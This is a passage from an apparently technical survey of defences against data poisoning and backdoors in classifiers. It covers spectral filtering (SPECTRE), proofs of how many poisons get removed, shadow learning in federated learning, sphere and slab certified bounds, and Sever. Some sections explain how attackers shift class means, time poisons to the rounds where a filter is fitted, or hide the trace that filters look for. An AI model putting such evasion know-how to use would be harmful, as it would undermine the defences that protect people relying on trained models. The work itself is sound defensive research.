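| Gaussian filter, C = 11 | 2.65 | 5.9 | 0.29 |
| Bounded-variance filter | 11 | 14.5 | 0.73 |

The University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025) shows that, in each round, the filter takes more weight from the poisons than from the clean examples. This limits how much clean data is lost, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter removes any minimum number of poisons.

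The 2017 code for the covariance, by contrast, allows no excess variance, so it nearly always goes on to look for outliers. Its tuned cutoff roughly determines how many examples it deletes, but the covariance theorem doesn't guarantee that the deleted examples are the poisoned ones.

SPECTRE's final step deletes the examples with the highest scores, so guaranteeing removal requires proving that poisons score higher than clean examples after whitening with the estimated covariance.

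### The theorem of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues proved such a guarantee in 2022 and describe it as the first theoretical justification for defences based on robust covariance estimation. They make three assumptions:

- The clean and poisoned features are independent draws from two Gaussian distributions, mixed in the proportions 1−ε and ε. This is Huber contamination, so the attacker doesn't see the clean sample.
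- After whitening with the clean covariance, the poisons have variance at most ξ in every direction, where ξ is below 1. The poisons are therefore more tightly grouped than the clean examples.
- The poison rate is below some constant, and the number of examples is at least about k²/ε³, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Then for every positive whole number m there are constants c and c′ with the following property. If

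$$\rho \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi},$$

then with probability at least 9/10, poisons make up at most a share c′εᵐ of the examples that survive the filter. A larger m needs a larger c. For 125 poisons among 5,125 examples, ε³ is about 0.000015, so if c′ were 1, the filter would leave less than a tenth of one poisoned image on average. The proof doesn't give values for c or c′.

**Whitening.** The proof starts from the error bound for the covariance filter, which is of order ε log(1/ε) relative to the true covariance. After whitening with this estimate, the covariance of the whole group is

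$$(1-\varepsilon)I + \varepsilon\tilde\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\tilde\Delta\tilde\Delta^{\top} + E, \qquad \|E\| = O\big(\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

where the tildes mark whitened quantities and E collects the errors.

**The top eigenvector.** The Davis–Kahan theorem, from 1970, limits how far an eigenvector can turn when someone perturbs a matrix. The sine of the angle is at most a constant times the size of the perturbation divided by the gap between the eigenvalues. Here the poisons' own spread and the errors perturb the matrix by about ε(log(1/ε) + ξ), and the gap is about ερ². The angle θ between the top eigenvector v and the separation therefore satisfies

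$$\sin\theta \;\lesssim\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi)}{\varepsilon\rho^2} \;=\; \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)+\xi}{\rho^2}.$$

The factor ε cancels. If ρ² is a large enough multiple of log(1/ε) + ξ, the angle is at most 60 degrees and the two centres are at least ρ/2 apart along v.

**Counting the tail.** The filter deletes 1.5εn examples. Between 0.5εn and 1.5εn of them must be clean, depending on how many poisons it catches. Because the clean features are Gaussian along v, this fixes the cutoff t to within a narrow range. If Q(t) is the share of a standard Gaussian above t, the cutoff lies between Q⁻¹(3ε/4) and Q⁻¹(ε/4), apart from small errors. A poison survives only if it falls short of the cutoff, and the share that do is at most

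$$Q\!\left(\frac{v^{\top}\tilde\Delta - t}{\sqrt{\xi}}\right).$$

The cutoff grows only like √log(1/ε), so a large enough constant c makes this share smaller than any chosen power of ε.

The printed proof has two small errors. One lemma multiplies the surviving share by n, a factor that belongs in the count of survivors. The proof also assumes that the robust mean's error is of order ε/k for a large enough sample, but the filter's theorem guarantees only an error of order ε√log(1/ε) at any sample size. With 125 poisons and the constant set to 1, that error would move the cutoff by about 0.05 standard deviations, so the conclusion should still hold after the correction.

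Tran and colleagues' condition has 1/ε where this one has log(1/ε). After whitening, it requires ρ to be at least √(6/ε), which is 11 at a poison rate of 5% and 77 at 0.1%. Over the same range, √(log(1/ε) + ξ) with ξ = 0.25 rises only from 1.8 to 2.7. The difference comes partly from Gaussian tails and partly from the whitening. If the user knows only an upper limit on the clean variance, the variance the poisons add, about ερ², has to exceed that limit to be detectable. After accurate whitening, it only has to exceed an error of order ε log(1/ε).

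### Numbers for 125 poisons

With 125 poisons among 5,125 examples, the proof puts the cutoff between 2.1 and 2.5 standard deviations. The table uses a cutoff of 2.5 and sets ξ to 0.25, so the poisons have a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column uses the largest angle that the proof allows.

| Separation ρ | Poisons left if v points exactly along the separation | Poisons left if v is 60 degrees off |
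|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 122 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 105 |
| 5 | practically none | 62 |
| 6 | practically none | 20 |
| 8 | practically none | 0.2 |

With limited data, the angle is in between. For 50 dimensions and 5,125 examples, a standard formula for large random matrices gives an angle of about 29 degrees at ρ = 3, even if the whitening is exact. About 50 poisons would then survive instead of 20. At ρ = 5 the angle is about 12 degrees, and the filter still catches nearly all the poisons.

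These calculations assume ideal Gaussian data, and the theorem doesn't apply to a class of this size. At k = 50 and this poison rate, k²/ε³ is about 170 million examples. Even in one dimension, it is about 69,000. The constants could change these figures, but they would have to be extremely small to bring the requirement down to 5,125. The theorem therefore offers an explanation of why SPECTRE works in experiments, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

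Two other conditions of the proof differ from the experiments. The proof covers scoring by the top eigenvector alone, whereas SPECTRE uses QUE scores with α = 4. The single-pixel attack with 500 trucks also almost certainly violates the limit on the poisons' spread, since the top component was 35.7 degrees from the separation. If the poisons' whitened variance were below 1 in every direction, they would lower the variance perpendicular to the separation and could hardly turn the top component that far.

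A wide spread also weakens the last step of the proof. With ξ = 4, about 13 of 125 poisons would fall below the cutoff at ρ = 5, even if v were perfectly aligned. QUE scores handled the single-pixel attack well in practice, but nobody seems to have proved a removal bound for them.

### From few poisons to a clean model

A bound on the surviving poisons doesn't by itself guarantee anything about the retrained network. To get such a guarantee, Wang and colleagues rely on early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted every example.

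Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, studied networks with one hidden layer trained on data with some wrong labels. The inputs form tight clusters, and all the examples in a cluster should have the same label. They proved that after a certain number of training steps, a wide enough network predicts the correct label for every example, including the mislabeled ones. While the weights are close to their starting values, the network can fit only patterns that a whole cluster shares, so it predicts the majority label in each cluster. To fit the wrong labels, the weights have to move much further, which takes many more steps.

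In an experiment on handwritten digits, Li and colleagues gave up to half of the training images random labels. A network stopped early in training still assigned the true label to nearly all the images, but one trained for 200 passes through the data learned the wrong labels almost perfectly.

The theorem represents labels as numbers between −1 and 1 and allows the share of wrong labels in each cluster to be at most an eighth of the gap between neighbouring labels. With ten evenly spaced classes the gap is 2/9, so the limit is 1/36, or 2.8%. Wang and colleagues get the same figure but apply it to the poisoned share of the whole data set, which is too loose a limit when all the poisons come from one class. If the trucks formed a single cluster, 125 poisons beside 5,000 correctly labelled trucks would make up 2.4% of it, and 500 would make up 9.1%. For the theorem to apply, a filter could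 leave at most 142 poisons.

The other assumptions are much further from real training. Each cluster has to be very tight, with a radius that shrinks with the square of the number of clusters, and Li and colleagues corrupt only labels. Their result covers a backdoor only if a truck with the trigger still lies close to the centre of a truck cluster. Even without the trigger, photographs of different trucks are unlikely to form such a tight cluster, because they differ by far more than one pixel.

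Experiments support early stopping at low poison rates. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 3% malicious participants, its accuracy reached 99% while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. With 25% malicious participants, the network learned the backdoor before the main task. Early stopping therefore needs a filter to lower the poison rate first.

The two steps also need different networks, because the filter needs features from a network that has learned the trigger, while the final model has to stop training before it learns it.

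### Backdoor leakage and shadow learning

If the data is filtered once and the model is retrained from scratch, the surviving poisons affect only one training run. In federated learning, where many participants (clients) train one model together, the poisons that get through in each round add up. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage.

In the experiments, the server picks 50 clients in each round. Each malicious client holds ten images with a 5 × 5 pixel black square in one corner and a false label, such as sevens labelled as ones. If 3% of the clients are malicious, they send about 18,000 contributions over 12,000 rounds, and a filter that caught 95% of these would still let about 900 through.

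Each client sends the server only the average feature vector of its images with the target label, and SPECTRE looks for outliers among these 32-dimensional averages. If it estimates the covariance from one round, as the pseudocode specifies, it has only 50 vectors. Sampling error alone would then spread clean variances from about 0.04 to 3.2, so it isn't surprising that some malicious clients get through.

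Wang and colleagues' remedy, shadow learning, trains two models. The backbone model learns from all the clients and so acquires the backdoor. Once its accuracy on the target label has settled, the server uses its features to fit a SPECTRE filter. The server then trains a second network, the shadow model, from scratch on the clients that pass the filter, and stops when its accuracy on the target label levels off. At test time the backbone classifies every image. If it predicts the target label, the shadow model classifies the image again, and that second prediction is final. An attack succeeds only if the final prediction is the target label, so the shadow model must also misclassify the triggered image.

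The table compares attack success rates under SPECTRE alone and under shadow learning. Tiny ImageNet is a set of 100,000 small photographs, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data | SPECTRE alone, 15% malicious | Shadow learning, 15% | SPECTRE alone, 45% malicious | Shadow learning, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 1.4% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
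| CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 7.7% | 84.7% | 22.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.2% | 7.2% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

On the digits, shadow learning kept accuracy above 99.5%. Early stopping with no filter did much worse when 45% of the clients were malicious. SPECTRE with early stopping but no backbone came fairly close to the full method as long as the data didn't change. The backbone matters more when the data changes, because a shadow model that starts from scratch may see too few examples of the other classes.

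Changing data also exposed a weakness in shadow learning. In one test, honest clients gradually had fewer images with the target label while malicious clients kept all of theirs. The attack success rate was 14.7% when poisons made up 26% of the images with that label, and 74.6% when they made up 64%. Stopping the shadow model earlier cut these rates to 4.2% and 33.8% but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. No robust estimator can be expected to work at 64%, because poisons are the majority.

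An attacker who knows when the server fits its filter can concentrate malicious clients in those rounds. Wang and colleagues gave such an attacker an average of 30% of the clients over 150 rounds, 30 of which the server used for fitting. The attack success rate stayed below 5% when fewer than 40% of the clients in the fitting rounds were malicious. It rose as that share approached 60%, then fell because the attacker had too few malicious clients left for the other rounds.

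The same leakage could affect anyone who keeps updating one model on new batches of data and filters each batch separately. A user who can store the data avoids this by retraining from scratch on everything that has passed the filter, but a few poisons missed in each batch would still add up and could eventually exceed the minimum that the backdoor needs.

### Guarantees since 2023

Nobody seems to have proved a stronger removal theorem for robust whitening since 2022. Later papers make different assumptions or guarantee something other than removal. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a trigger is fundamentally indistinguishable from the features already in a data set, so some assumption is unavoidable.

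*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) flags an example if either of two scores is suspicious and proves a bound for finite samples. Suppose one score misses on average at most 5% of a certain kind of poison. If the data contain 125 such poisons, the chance of catching fewer than 85% of them is at most 8%. With 500, it is at most 0.005%. The bound holds for any distribution of features, but it takes the miss rate as given, and bounding that rate is the hard part of the problem. The thresholds must also be chosen without looking at the data under test. The paper states that it doesn't guarantee the final attack success rate.

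*RPP* replaces the condition on features with a condition on the trigger. Under an assumption about the target class, it guarantees detection of any poisoned image whose trigger is larger than a radius computed from the network's predictions and the amount of random noise the method adds. The user can't check this condition without knowing the trigger. The guarantee doesn't cover triggers below the radius, but *RPP* reports experiments in which attacks with such triggers rarely succeed in normal settings.

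*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that, as far as the information in the data is concerned, filtering out enough poisons is both necessary and sufficient for learning a classifier that resists the backdoor. The classifier has to minimise the robust loss, which is the highest loss that any allowed change to an input can cause.

This suggests a check on the filtered data. If the allowed changes include the trigger, no classifier can have a low robust loss on both a clean truck and a triggered truck labelled "deer". A low robust loss on the training data would then mean that few poisons remain. In tests on handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisons, and classifiers with a low training loss also had a low robust loss on test images. But the user has to guess a set of changes that includes the trigger, and this set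 must be large even if the trigger is a single pixel that can take any colour.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies individual predictions without deleting suspected poisons. The method trains on random subsamples of the data and adds noise to the features, labels and test inputs. It then proves that a prediction would stay the same under any attack within stated limits on the number of poisons and the size of the changes. This guarantee covers the model's output, which matters more than the number of poisons removed, but it does not hold if the attack exceeds those limits.

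In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove backdoors from a trained model without detecting them. They run the model on several random inputs related to a suspicious input, rather than on the suspicious input itself, and combine the outputs. A backdoor that affects only a few chosen inputs is unlikely to affect the random ones.

One of their methods combines the answers with a robust mean, which averages the medians of small batches. The more familiar median of means fails when most batches contain an outlier. At a corruption rate of 5%, about 64% of batches of 20 do. A few outliers barely move a batch's median, so averaging the medians still works if the clean data are symmetric.

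Their proofs require the true labels to be close to a function with a known structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution. Nobody has shown that the labels "deer" and "truck" are close to such a function of an image's pixels.

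## Distance filters with certified loss bounds for linear models

A proof can also bound the trained model's loss directly, without counting the poisons that get past the filter. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived such a bound for linear classifiers in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker uses no trigger and wants the model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds εn points of its choice to n clean ones. As in SPECTRE, ε is the ratio of poisons to clean points, so 3% means three poisons for every hundred clean points.

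### The sphere and the slab

There are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with means μ₊ and μ₋. The sphere filter keeps a point only if it lies within a distance r of the mean of its labelled class. The slab filter projects the point onto the line joining the two class means and keeps it only if the projection is close enough to that of its own class mean:

$$\|x-\mu_y\| \le r_y, \qquad \big|(x-\mu_y)^{\top}(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\big| \le s_y .$$

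The second formula doesn't divide by the distance between the means, so the slab's half-width in ordinary units is $s_y$ divided by that distance. The sphere restricts every direction equally, while the slab restricts only the direction in which the classes differ most obviously. Neither filter uses a covariance.

### From a filter to a bound on the loss

A linear classifier with weights θ gives an input x the score θᵀx and predicts the score's sign. The margin of an example with label y = ±1 is yθᵀx, which is positive when the prediction is right. Steinhardt and colleagues train with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx). This loss is zero once the margin reaches 1 and at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate.

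Write $L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$ for the average loss on the clean data, F for the set of points that pass the filter, and $\hat\theta$ for the model that minimises the total loss on the clean data and the surviving poisons. Then for any other model θ,

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta) \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{poisons}}\ell(\hat\theta) \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{poisons}}\ell(\theta) \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

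The first step holds because losses are never negative. The second holds because $\hat\theta$ minimises the sum, and the third because replacing each poisoned point with the worst point the filter allows cannot lower the sum. We write U(θ) for the right-hand side. Since the chain holds for every θ, the loss the attacker can cause is at most the minimum of U over all models.

Extending this bound to the error on new data relies on two approximations. The clean training loss has to be close to the test loss, which regularisation and a large sample ensure. The filter must also keep the clean data that matter, because the proof assumes that training uses all the clean points. This second assumption is less likely to hold, since Steinhardt and colleagues suggest thresholds that remove about 30% of the data.

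Suppose, for example, that θ has length 1 and points along the line joining the class means, that both means have margin 2, and that every clean example has a margin of at least 1, so the clean loss is zero. With a sphere of radius 3, the worst point that passes has margin 2 − 3 = −1 and loss 2. At ε = 0.03 the poisons add at most 0.03 × 2 = 0.06, so the model misclassifies at most 6% of the clean examples. A slab of half-width 1 along the same direction admits only points with a margin of at least 1, so the poisons add no loss at any ε.

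The slab is less useful when the best classifier doesn't point along that line. If the clean data require a θ tilted 30 degrees from it, the class mean has a margin of only 1.73. A poisoned point can move 1 unit along the line and 2.83 units across it without leaving the sphere, which reduces its margin to −0.55. The poisoned points can then add 0.046 to the loss, most of what they could add with no slab.

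The sphere filter gets weaker as features are added. If the clean data had variance 1 in each of 784 directions, a typical example would lie 28 units from the mean, and the radius would have to be at least that large to keep it. A point that far out could have a loss of 27, and 3% of such points would add 0.81 to the average loss.

### Computing the bound and an attack together

U is convex, so a computer can minimise it step by step. Steinhardt and colleagues treat the minimisation as a repeated game between a learner, who picks a model, and an attacker, who picks a point. The learner starts with θ = 0, and each round has three steps:

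1. Find the point in F with the highest loss under the current θ, and add it to the attack.
2. Compute U(θ) and remember the lowest value so far, U*.
3. Move θ a small step in the direction that reduces U.

For the hinge loss, step 1 minimizes the margin inside the sphere and the slab, which is a quadratic program that standard software solves. After εn rounds, U* is an upper bound on the damage from any attack, and the εn points form an attack that the user can run.

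The two numbers come out close to each other. In each round the learner pays U(θ), because the attacker has chosen the worst point for that θ. A single fixed model playing against the same points would pay, on average, exactly its training loss on the clean data plus the finished attack. The learner's regret is the amount by which its total payment exceeds that of the best fixed model, so

$$U^* - L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \frac{\text{Regret}(\varepsilon n)}{\varepsilon n},$$

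where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the training loss after the attack. With a suitable step size, the right-hand side shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn). For 13,007 clean examples, that is 0.05 at ε = 3% and 0.016 at ε = 30%, ignoring constants. The guarantee concerns the training loss, which includes the loss on the poisons. An attack that nearly reaches the bound could still do less harm on clean inputs if the model fails to fit the poisons.

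### Images resisted the attack and text did not

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class means, which the poisons couldn't affect, and tested it on two image problems. In MNIST-1-7, a classifier must tell handwritten ones from sevens using 784 pixels. Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, which a pretrained network had turned into vectors of 2,048 features. On both, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. The algorithm's attack beat two simpler ones, which flipped labels or moved points by gradient descent, and it put most of its poisons close to a single spot on the edge of F.

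The two text problems were much easier to attack. The Enron set has 4,137 emails to sort into spam and non-spam by the presence of 5,166 words, and the IMDB set has 25,000 reviews described by 89,527 words. On IMDB, 3% poison (750 reviews) raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true means. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more room without moving the classes further apart. The certificate was also looser on text, with a wide gap between the bound and what the attack achieved, because the bound doesn't take into account that real documents contain only whole numbers of words.

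Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, later proved this explanation correct for Gaussian classes. Linear models resist poisoning when the classes are far apart and vary little, and the set of permitted points is small. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found attacks that pass a broad range of such filters and, with 3% poison, raise the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

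### When the poisons can move the class means

A real user has to estimate the class means from the suspect data. When Steinhardt and colleagues made the filter do this, the image problems became vulnerable too:

| Data | Error without poison | Known means, 30% poison | Estimated means, 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

If the classes are equal in size and the attacker puts all its poisons in one of them, the poisons make up 37.5% of that class at ε = 30%. If they are together at a distance D from the clean mean, the estimated mean shifts towards them and is only 0.625D away. A sphere of radius r then admits poisons up to 1.6r from the clean mean. In the small case above, the furthest poison moves from 3 units to 4.8, and the most the poisons can add to the loss rises from 0.60 to 1.14. A slab with the same half-width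 of 1 now admits points with a loss of 0.6; previously, it admitted only points with zero loss. The actual attack on MNIST-1-7 did more than this, because moving one mean also rotates the line between the means. The poisons were inside the rotated slab, on the far side of the other class.

Small amounts of poison did much less harm. Up to ε = 5%, the highest training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12. If all the poison at ε = 5% went into one class, it would make up 9.1% of that class, the same share as 500 truck images added to 5,000 deer images.

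Robust mean estimation is meant to close this gap between known and estimated means. At a share of 9.1%, poisons inside the sphere can shift the ordinary mean by a tenth of the radius, or about 2.8 standard deviations with 784 features of variance 1. The iterative filter's error is of order √ε in any dimension, or about 0.3 with the constant set to 1. It wouldn't protect MNIST-1-7 at ε = 30%, though, because poisons make up 37.5% of a class there, and the reweighting methods described earlier lose their guarantee at a third. A better mean estimate can at best restore the known-means results, which were already bad on IMDB.

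Clean reference data can also prevent an attacker from shifting the filter. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studies sphere and slab filters built from an initial data set that the attacker can't alter, though the attacker may know the filter exactly. The user with the suspect deer can't use this defense because they have no such data.

### Filtering gradients

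The sphere and slab filters score an example by its position, whether or not it affects the model. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) scores an example by its effect on the model, using the gradient of its loss, a vector that shows how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. Sever trains the model normally, computes every example's gradient at the trained weights, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then deletes the examples whose gradients are furthest from the average along that direction, retrains and repeats. Tran and colleagues apply the same score to feature vectors.

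Sever relies on the same fact as the iterative filter, that a small group can shift a mean only by adding a lot of variance. At the trained weights, the gradients average to zero. If the clean examples have an average gradient g, the poisons must have shifted the average by ‖g‖. Poisons that keep the weights far from those the clean data would produce therefore make the gradients vary visibly along g.

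Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, Sever ends with weights at which the true average gradient is of order σ√ε, regardless of dimension, where ε is now the poisons' share of all the data. For a convex loss, this also bounds the excess loss. For a neural network, it guarantees only a point where the loss is nearly flat, and the loss there may still be high. Even for the hinge loss, which is convex, the guarantee is weak, because the bound on the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), ignoring logarithms, or about 0.32 at ε = 1% with the constant set to 1.

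Diakonikolas and colleagues attacked the Enron spam filter with the methods of Koh and colleagues, using 96 settings, and compared Sever with filters that delete points by distance, loss or gradient size. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the alternatives and 3% without poison. A second task was to predict from 410 features how strongly drug candidates act on a protein. With 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without poison. Once there was enough poison, most of the alternatives did worse than no filter because they mainly deleted good data.

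At 3% poison, Sever's worst error on Enron rose to 13.53%. In 6 of 48 attacks, the model classified some of the poisons correctly after the first round of training, so their gradients were zero and Sever couldn't detect them. Once Sever had deleted the others, the model began to misclassify the undetected ones. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six attacks. The researchers added that round after looking at the results, and a user would have to guess how many rounds are enough.

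Tran and colleagues tried a group of robust training methods that includes Sever on their backdoored networks. They write that these methods couldn't reliably detect the poisons, but give no figures. The poisons were probably hidden because a large network can fit both the mislabelled trucks and the real deer, which leaves all their gradients close to zero by the end of training. Deleting some poisons on Enron exposed the rest, but a network that has learned the trigger should still fit the mislabelled trucks that remain.

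### What a bound on average loss leaves out

A backdoor can leave the average loss on clean inputs unchanged. Take a linear model with one feature that is 0 in every clean input and 1 when the trigger is present. A weight of 3 on that feature changes the class of a triggered input by raising its score from −2 to +1, but leaves every clean score unchanged. The certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues would still hold, but it would not protect the user from this backdoor.

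An average can also hide damage to single inputs. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study how many training labels an attacker must flip to change a linear classifier's prediction on one chosen input. For one "0" in a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, two flips were enough to allow the answer "4". Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they compute upper and lower bounds. Their definition is pessimistic because it counts an attack as successful if some linear classifier fits the altered labels and gives the attacker's answer, even though training might not choose that classifier.

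The bound also requires a convex loss. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that with a non-convex loss, the attacker could steer training into a bad local minimum. This rules out training a whole network, but not training a linear classifier on top of a network with fixed weights, as they did on Dogfish. That network must have learned its features from clean data, whereas SPECTRE's features come from a network trained on data that included the poisons. Computing the certificate also requires the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues intend it for testing a defence on known data sets before anyone deploys it.

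### Newer certificates for classifiers on fixed features

Some recent methods also cover triggered inputs. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows training step by step and computes, for each weight, an interval that contains its value under every permitted attack. A prediction is safe if it is the same for all weights in those intervals. The paper applies this to retinal scans, retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network on batches of 6,000 images, half of them from a new disease class. An attacker would have to mislabel at least 600 images per batch before the certified accuracy fell to that of the network without retraining.

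Their backdoor result was much weaker. The certificate has to hold for every permitted change to the test image, and a change of 0.009 per pixel pushed certified accuracy below 50% even with no poison in the training data. A trigger that sets one pixel to an arbitrary colour is a far larger change. The intervals also overstate what an attacker can do. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overestimate by writing the attack, every training step and the test as one optimisation problem. This gives an exact answer, but so far only for small linear models with a fixed starting point and a fixed order of the data.

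*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that uses the fixed features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and only a few labelled examples per class. The classifier measures the distance from a test image to each example, drops the largest and smallest distances in each class, averages the rest, and combines the result with how well the image matches the class name. Trimming works because each distance is a single number, so the attacker can't hide poisons by spreading a small shift over thousands of features. If three of a class's ten examples are poisoned and three distances are dropped at each end, the attacker can't push the average above that of the four largest clean distances. On one standard set of photographs, the method certified 92% of predictions as correct whatever three poisons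 the attacker chose, compared with 70% for the best earlier method.

This certificate applies to any image the classifier receives, including one with a trigger. If it holds, the poisons haven't changed the classifier's answer. It doesn't cover a backdoor in CLIP itself, and it depends on there being only a few poisons.

Rose and Oprea tested their certificate, which works for any learning algorithm, on the same task, telling ones from sevens. The attacker could alter 2% of the training images, and each test image, by a total distance of at most 1. They certified correct predictions for just over 45% of test images, which required training 10,000 models. For attacks without a trigger, Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% with fifteen times as much poison, although their filter was given the true class means.

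## Whether a working backdoor must leave a separable trace

A certificate for a classifier's answer holds even if no one can find the poisoned examples, but a filter can only delete examples that differ measurably from clean ones. The filter's value against untried attacks therefore depends on whether a backdoor can work without leaving such a difference.

### Why training should amplify a trigger

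Tran and colleagues expect training to strengthen the trigger's signal because the trigger nearly determines the label. They therefore think an attacker who wants to stay hidden must either rule out spectral signatures altogether or show that backpropagation never creates them.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, add a second explanation. The trigger has little to do with what trucks or deer look like, so a network that fits the poisoned data learns two unrelated tasks. It need not give similar features to a deer it recognises by its shape and a truck it recognises by one pixel.

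Both explanations describe what training tends to do, and results from a wide range of attacks support them. But neither shows that a backdoor would fail if the two groups had the same features.

### What success requires of the features

Most networks end in a linear layer, which gives class c the score $w_c^{\top}h + b_c$ for an image with features h. The network prefers "deer" to "truck" when

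$$(w_{\text{deer}}-w_{\text{truck}})^{\top}h + b_{\text{deer}}-b_{\text{truck}} > 0 .$$

Clean trucks fall on the negative side of this plane, so a working backdoor must move triggered trucks away from them, to the positive side. But the filter compares triggered trucks with clean deer, which are also on the positive side.

If a network gave every triggered truck the feature vector of a randomly chosen real deer, the attack would succeed every time, and no filter working on that layer could do better than chance. Ordinary training may never produce such a network, but the definition of a successful backdoor allows it.

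The poisoned images are pictures of trucks, so a network that ignored the pixel would place them among the trucks, far from the deer. An earlier layer may still preserve some of that difference and so contain a trace. This doesn't help with label-consistent attacks, whose poisoned images are pictures of deer.

Parekh states a proposition that resembles the missing guarantee. If a model with a linear last layer sometimes outputs the attacker's target class on triggered inputs and sometimes classifies clean inputs correctly, then some direction separates at least one triggered example from at least one clean one. This follows almost directly from the inequality above, with the difference between the two classes' weights as the direction.

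The proposition is of little help to a filter because it covers only a single pair of examples, and a plane can separate any two distinct points. The clean example in the pair is also one that the network classified differently, such as a clean truck, but the filter needs to separate poisons from clean deer. The plane doesn't do this, since every deer that the network classifies correctly is on the same side as the poisons.

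### Three claims that don't imply one another

"The poisons are separable" can mean any of the following:

1. Some direction in feature space separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones with the same label.
2. At the given number of examples and poison rate, the poisons add enough variance along that direction for a user without labels to find it.
3. A fast algorithm can find it.

A filter needs all three, and each can be true when the next is false.

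Even the first claim can be true of pure noise in high dimension. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that when there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions, a plane can split the points into almost any two groups. The "deer" group has 5,500 vectors with 4,096 features, so a plane could probably separate a random 500 of them from the rest even if every image were clean. The claim is meaningful only if the plane also separates examples that weren't used to choose it.

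Poisons can be well separated from clean data without being visible. Suppose an attacker adds 62 poisons to 5,000 clean deer images, enough for a strong label-consistent attack. If the features are Gaussian and perfectly whitened, and the poisons' mean is 6 clean standard deviations from the deer mean, a plane halfway between the two groups would misclassify only about one example in 740. Placing that plane requires knowing the direction that separates the groups.

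A user without labels has to find the direction from the variance. A standard result on large random matrices says that the top principal component carries information about the separation only if

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\rho^2 > \sqrt{k/n}.$$

With all 4,096 features, this requires ρ above 8.6, so the top component would be practically unrelated to the poisons. With 50 features, a ρ of 2.9 is enough if the projection onto 50 dimensions has kept the separation.

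Parekh's fully collapsed network, where only the classifier trained on labelled examples worked well, shows a similar gap. Some of Parekh's other reported failures are less convincing. On a model with 3 billion parameters, scoring examples by their distance from the centre gave an AUC of 0.001, which the paper describes as near chance. But an AUC of 0.001 means the triggered examples were nearly always closer to the centre than the clean ones, so a detector that reversed the score would have caught nearly all of them.

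A backdoor's trace can be visible but too slow to find. This is true of the poisons described earlier, which are placed to match a Gaussian's first three moments. They double the variance along the hidden direction, but with far fewer than d² examples, only an exponentially slow search could find that direction. Reducing the data to a few dozen dimensions makes d² examples practical to collect, but again this helps only if the separation survives the projection. An attacker who edits images would also struggle to place feature vectors this precisely, so for now the problem matters more in theory than in practice.

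### Triggers that are natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues question whether poisoned examples are outliers. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Networks trained on these pictures became more likely to classify an image as a cat when a hat appeared on something else. Pictures of cats in hats are unusual but legitimate, and a data set could contain many of them by accident.

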